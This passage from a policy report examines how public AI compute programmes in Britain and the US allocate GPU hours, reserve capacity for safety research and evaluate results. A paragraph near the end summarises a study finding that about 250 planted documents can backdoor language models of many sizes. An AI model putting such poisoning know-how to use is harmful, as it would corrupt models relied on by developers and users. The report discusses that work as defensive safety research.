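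NERSC returned the hours to the manager responsible for the same field of science, who could give them to other projects in that field. For a safety reserve, that arrangement would help only other safety researchers. Unclaimed safety hours should go to the general queue if the aim is to limit crowding-out. The formula also needs an exception for delays the programme causes, since a team waiting for a hazard review cannot use its hours.

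Co-funding rules address the crowding-out of other spending, not of other users. UKRI limits the subsidy more tightly for larger firms and for work closer to the market. A medium-sized firm can receive compute worth up to 60% of a project's eligible costs for industrial research, and 35% for experimental development. A firm that receives £35,000 of compute for experimental development must therefore contribute £65,000. But it can count salaries that it was going to pay anyway, so the rule limits the size of the subsidy without ensuring that the compute is additional to what the firm would have bought itself. A stronger rule would require the firm to keep its GPU spending during the award at or above the previous year's level.

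The NSF task force considered a more radical remedy called "green stamps". NSF's scientific divisions would receive tokens for computing time and pass them to researchers along with their grants, and the centres would compete for the tokens. Each division would then have to decide how much it valued compute. The task force liked the aims but worried about a later step in which tokens became ordinary cash, because researchers might spend it on short-term needs and leave no money for large machines. A programme could adopt the safer part of the idea by giving each research council and the safety body a published number of hours and letting them trade any surplus.

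#### Adding capacity

Adding new machines is the only way a programme can support safety research without taking compute hours from other users. The NAIRR Task Force proposed investing $750 million every two years in new resources that would each last six years, so that three generations would eventually run at the same time. This schedule would avoid the sudden drops in capacity that Britain faces when many machines age together.

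However, users tend to take up whatever compute governments build. Usage at the NSF centres in 1995 was an estimated 4.5 times its 1993 level, yet the unmet share of requests had been growing. Canada met 24% of demand for GPUs in 2022 and 31% in 2025. Technopolis expects British demand for AI compute to rise about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion, while AIRR is due to grow twentyfold by 2030.

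Those British totals should be treated with caution. Salmon reports that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, and that share would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI, running continuously, could supply only about 1% of those hours, so the two estimates cannot both refer to hours on public machines like it. The survey also over-represents people who already use national facilities. The forecast is good evidence that a shortage will continue, but not of how large it will be.

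New capacity also makes it easier to introduce a reserve, because researchers object less when a programme sets aside part of a new machine than when it takes away hours they already depend on. For a first year on Isambard-AI, a programme could start with the 2 million GPU-hours suggested earlier for safety research, release unclaimed hours every quarter and guarantee small projects a minimum allocation. After each call, it would publish the share of demand it met inside and outside the reserve. If safety applicants were getting most of what they asked for while good projects in the open pool missed out, it would shrink the reserve before the next call.

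## Measuring whether the allocation worked

To find out whether the compute hours it awarded did any good, a programme has to decide what counts as a result, then estimate how many of those results researchers would have produced without an award. Figures on how much demand it met do not measure this.

### Hours, papers and satisfied users

Hours delivered are the easiest figure to collect because the scheduling program already records them, but they measure how much a machine was used, not what the work was worth. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects from Isambard-AI's first year. A team at University College London has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages. A Manchester team adapted a weather model to map British air pollution in two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. Counting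 only hours would make the language project look over 1,300 times as valuable.

Counting papers comes closer to measuring results, but papers arrive late, and firms with trade secrets may publish nothing. Citation counts add another problem because a few researchers receive most of the citations. In *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss research grants, 6.8% of researchers accounted for half of all citations. If a programme supports 20 papers, of which 19 have five citations each and one has 905, the average is 50, although the typical paper has five. A programme that reports average citations should also report the median.

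User surveys can reveal slow queues or poor support, but people who receive free computing time and hope for more have little reason to criticise the programme. These surveys also leave out everyone whose application failed.

### The evaluation of AIRR

London Economics's November 2026 evaluation of AIRR cost the government £265,224, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts. That is about 0.1% of the £250 million programme. Under the contract, London Economics was to assess whether AIRR had improved access to compute and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI.

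Salmon reports that the consultants judged the early stages a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and around two-fifths said access had led to innovations, products or services. The evaluation also found that the people who run the machines had become more skilled and that universities and industry were working together more.

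Two-fifths is encouraging for such a young programme. But "innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a possible drug to a script that one laboratory uses, and the answers don't show how many would have appeared without the programme. Salmon also reports no finding on safer AI, although this was one of the contract's aims.

The evaluation came too early to measure most scientific results. The evaluation contract ended in March 2026, about eight months after Isambard-AI's full launch. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project on foundation models took 123 days, so many AIRR users could have finished a study by then, but few could have published it and seen others build on it. The government calls the report a baseline evaluation, and it may be most useful as a starting point for later ones. UKRI has allowed much longer for a separate evaluation of AI investments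 by its engineering and physical sciences council, a five-year study in three phases with the last results due in 2029/30 (UKRI, 2025).

The consultants found that capacity met demand, while the University of Bristol reports that every call for Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because a call with a fixed budget can be oversubscribed while GPUs elsewhere on the machine are idle.

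### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's investments in AI compute return £6 for every £1 of public spending. This figure covers AI compute investments in general, so it doesn't measure the return on AIRR or the value of safety research done there. Much of the return must also be a forecast, since Isambard-AI has been fully open for less than 18 months.

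Such forecasts depend heavily on how long the benefits last and how much of the work would have happened without the spending. Suppose £100 million of compute raises national output by £40 million a year. Over 15 years, without discounting later benefits, that adds up to £600 million, a return of six to one. If the benefits last only five years, the return falls to two to one. If they last 15 years but half the work would have gone ahead on other machines, it is three to one. A programme that publishes a ratio should publish these assumptions next to it.

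Ratios from different evaluations are also hard to compare. UKCEH's *Air quality research delivers £17 of benefits for every £1 invested* reports another commissioned estimate, based on benefits to society since 2010. The two studies value different things over different periods, so the air-quality ratio, though nearly three times the one for compute, doesn't show that air-quality research is a better investment. Economic forecasts for AI can also change quickly. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister acknowledged the government had taken its £400 billion figure from research Google had commissioned. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030.

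This method works especially badly for safety research, because the main benefit of that research is harm that doesn't happen. A project that reduces the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by one in a million is worth £1 million, but if the reduction is one in 100 million, it is worth £10,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the estimated value would depend almost entirely on the probability assumed.

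### What NAIRR reports

The American programme has mostly published counts of activity. NSF reports that the NAIRR pilot supported over 800 research projects and thousands of innovators and students, with more than 25 private-sector partners. These figures show that people wanted the resources and that NAIRR could deliver them. NSF adds that the pilot enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". NSF is right to say "may", because readers cannot tell from a count of supported projects which ones needed the support.

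Before its 24-month review of the operations center, NSF could follow a sample of rejected applicants. This would cost little, and NSF would learn more from it than from another count of users.

### Studies of supercomputers and research output

Researchers who use supercomputers tend to produce more prominent work. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, analysed more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for factors such as authors' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated that papers using neither AI nor supercomputers had a 5% chance of being novel, compared with 7% to 8% for papers using one and 16% for papers using both.

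The difference is large, but the team warns that it may not be causal, since more capable researchers and elite institutions may adopt these tools earlier. The team also identified supercomputer use from papers' acknowledgements, a method that found only 62% to 70% of the papers found by checking full texts. A programme can avoid this gap by giving each award a number and requiring authors to cite it.

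Such comparisons can mislead. In a 2015 American study, Amy Apon and colleagues compared universities with and without powerful computers of their own. Computer science departments showed no gain, but chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history departments produced research more efficiently at universities that had such a machine. Few historians use supercomputers, so at least part of the apparent benefit probably came from other advantages of those universities.

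Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of the language-technology papers with the most GPU capability were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rankings. Their data also depend on what authors choose to report, and even in 2025 only 57% of papers named an identifiable GPU model.

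### What would have happened without the award

None of these studies shows what the same researchers would have done if the programme had refused them, which is the comparison a programme most needs. Some would have dropped the project, while others would have rented GPUs, run a smaller version or waited for the next call. The Manchester team could probably have bought its 384 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $3 each, although the University of Bristol describes all ten projects as work the teams couldn't have done elsewhere. That description is more convincing for the teams that needed a secure British machine for patient data.

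Rejected applicants give a rough idea of what would have happened without the award. UKRI's *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (2023) followed funded and rejected applicants to a programme that supported businesses and researchers developing AI and data services. Half of the rejected applicants did not go ahead with their projects. Among participating businesses, 22% secured at least one equity investment, compared with 7% of rejected applicants. The grants may have helped, but reviewers had also tried to pick the strongest applicants, who might have attracted more investors anyway.

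A better method compares applicants who only just won with those who only just lost. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used it in 2011 to study grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggested that the effect was small because many of the applicants who narrowly lost had found money elsewhere. A compute programme could have a similarly small effect if rejected applicants can use other GPUs.

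### The draw as an experiment

Britain's Open Access call already provides a better comparison, because it draws lots among middle-tier applications. The winners and losers of a fair draw are alike, on average, in talent, topic, existing equipment and everything else, recorded or not. Later differences between them, beyond what chance would explain, are due to the award. The draw also deprives nobody of compute, since the programme would have had to reject some of these applicants anyway.

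The programme has to account for projects' unequal chances in the draw. In the earlier example of ten applications, the chance of winning ranged from 25% for a very large project to 100% for a small one. Suppose that 80 projects enter draws like this and that the awards make no difference.

| Projects | Chance of winning | Winners | Losers | Success rate with or without an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
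| 40 large | 25% | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 40 medium-sized | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40% |

Of the 30 winners, 14 succeed (47%), compared with 26 of the 50 losers (52%). Comparing winners with losers of the same size, large or medium, correctly shows that the awards have no effect. The winners' overall success rate is lower only because more of the losers were large projects. Projects that were certain to win have no losers to compare them with, so the comparison has to exclude them, along with the whole top tier.

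A few other rules keep the comparison fair:

- Winners who never use their hours still count as winners. Dropping them would remove the least organised teams from one group only.
- Losers who find compute elsewhere still count as losers, because their success is part of what would have happened without the award.
- Every applicant agrees to complete a short follow-up form, just as Open Access applicants already agree to review. Otherwise few losers would reply.
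- The people who judge the results don't know who won.

The experiment measures how awards affect middle-tier projects, and the effect on the best projects may differ. But the middle tier is the right group to study when deciding how many hours to offer, because it gains or loses most when the supply changes.

### How many projects the comparison needs

Suppose a project succeeds if it answers its main research question and makes the answer public within 18 months. The programme expects 40% of losers to succeed and wants to know whether an award raises the figure to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The standard values for those two choices are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number needed in each group is

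(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 94.

Slightly less rounding gives 95. Smaller effects need far more projects.

| Success without an award | Success with an award | Projects in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | About 40 |
| 40% | 60% | About 95 |
| 40% | 50% | About 385 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |

One call would not include enough projects to measure whether the allocation worked. In the example of ten applications, four projects had a real chance of either winning or losing, and on average 1.75 of them would win. Four such pools would use up the 8 million GPU-hours of the Open Access call and produce about 7 winners and 9 losers. After 12 calls, the programme would have 84 winners and 108 losers, and comparing them would be about as informative as comparing two groups of 95. With four calls a year, that would take three years, plus the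 time for the last projects to finish.

A trial with smaller awards would produce a result sooner. If there were more good applicants than Gateway awards, a lottery could select 95 winners, who would use at most 950,000 GPU-hours in total, about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. But the result would apply only to small awards, which may matter less to groups that have their own GPUs.

Knowing how many projects would have succeeded without an award would change how a programme judges its costs. Suppose 100 awards of 100,000 GPU-hours each are worth $30 million in total, and 60 of the projects succeed. Each success appears to cost $500,000. But if 40 would have succeeded anyway, the awards produced only 20 extra successes, at $1.5 million each.

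A safety reserve may have no rejected applicants to use as a comparison group, because the estimated 72 eligible projects a year would all fit within a reserve of 2 million GPU-hours. The programme could randomly assign half the projects to start at once and half to start six months later, then compare the two groups just before the second one starts. With 36 projects in each group, it could detect a rise in an outcome from about one-third of projects to two-thirds, but would probably miss a much smaller rise. Six months is a long wait for a group studying a new model, so urgent projects should be exempt from the delay and left out of the comparison.

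### Outcomes for safety research

Answering its research question is a reasonable minimum for a project, but it doesn't show whether the answer made any AI system safer. A programme could record several other outcomes, though each has a serious weakness as a measure of success.

| Outcome | What the programme records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Another team gets the same main result, preferably on a different model | A result can be correct and unimportant |
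| Use by developers | A company uses the method, data or finding when it trains or tests a model | Companies may not disclose it, and well-connected teams have an advantage |
| Use by evaluators | A testing body adopts the team's test | Evaluators may prefer a convenient test to a good one |
| Flaws found | Confirmed flaws, how serious they are and whether anyone fixed them | Teams can collect trivial flaws, and a careful search that finds nothing scores zero |
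| Clear negative results | The team shows that a promising method doesn't work | Teams can test methods that nobody expected to work |

The University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used synthetic datasets from Geodesic's safety project on Isambard-AI in its own experiments. This is good evidence that a developer found the work useful, but it doesn't show that any product became safer. The university also notes that major AI companies have begun publishing on safety in pretraining since the project finished, though they might have done so anyway. An independent replication would be more valuable evidence, since Geodesic could not repeat its own pretraining runs.

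The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used the machine to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where developers will collect it for training. Researchers had generally assumed that larger models would need proportionally more poisoned text. The team found that about 250 documents could install a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can trigger later, across a wide range of model sizes. A simple count of flaws would give this finding no more weight than a single prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards. One of the partners also had a great deal of its own compute, so the study might have gone ahead without public compute.

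A compute programme can do more to increase replication than any other outcome, because it can supply the compute to repeat a study. Setting aside 5% of a 2-million-hour reserve would provide 100,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for five pretraining runs of a model like Geodesic's or 11 repeats of a 9,000-hour reinforcement learning study. The programme should repeat the results that developers or evaluators rely on most, and give the work to a team that had no part in the original.

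Two specialists could review each project a year after its award ends, using a page of evidence from the team and, where possible, a statement from whoever used the result. They should report the outcomes separately, because a long list of minor flaws could hide a failed replication in a combined score. If a finding is too dangerous to publish, the reviewers could confirm it privately and the programme could count it in its totals without giving details.
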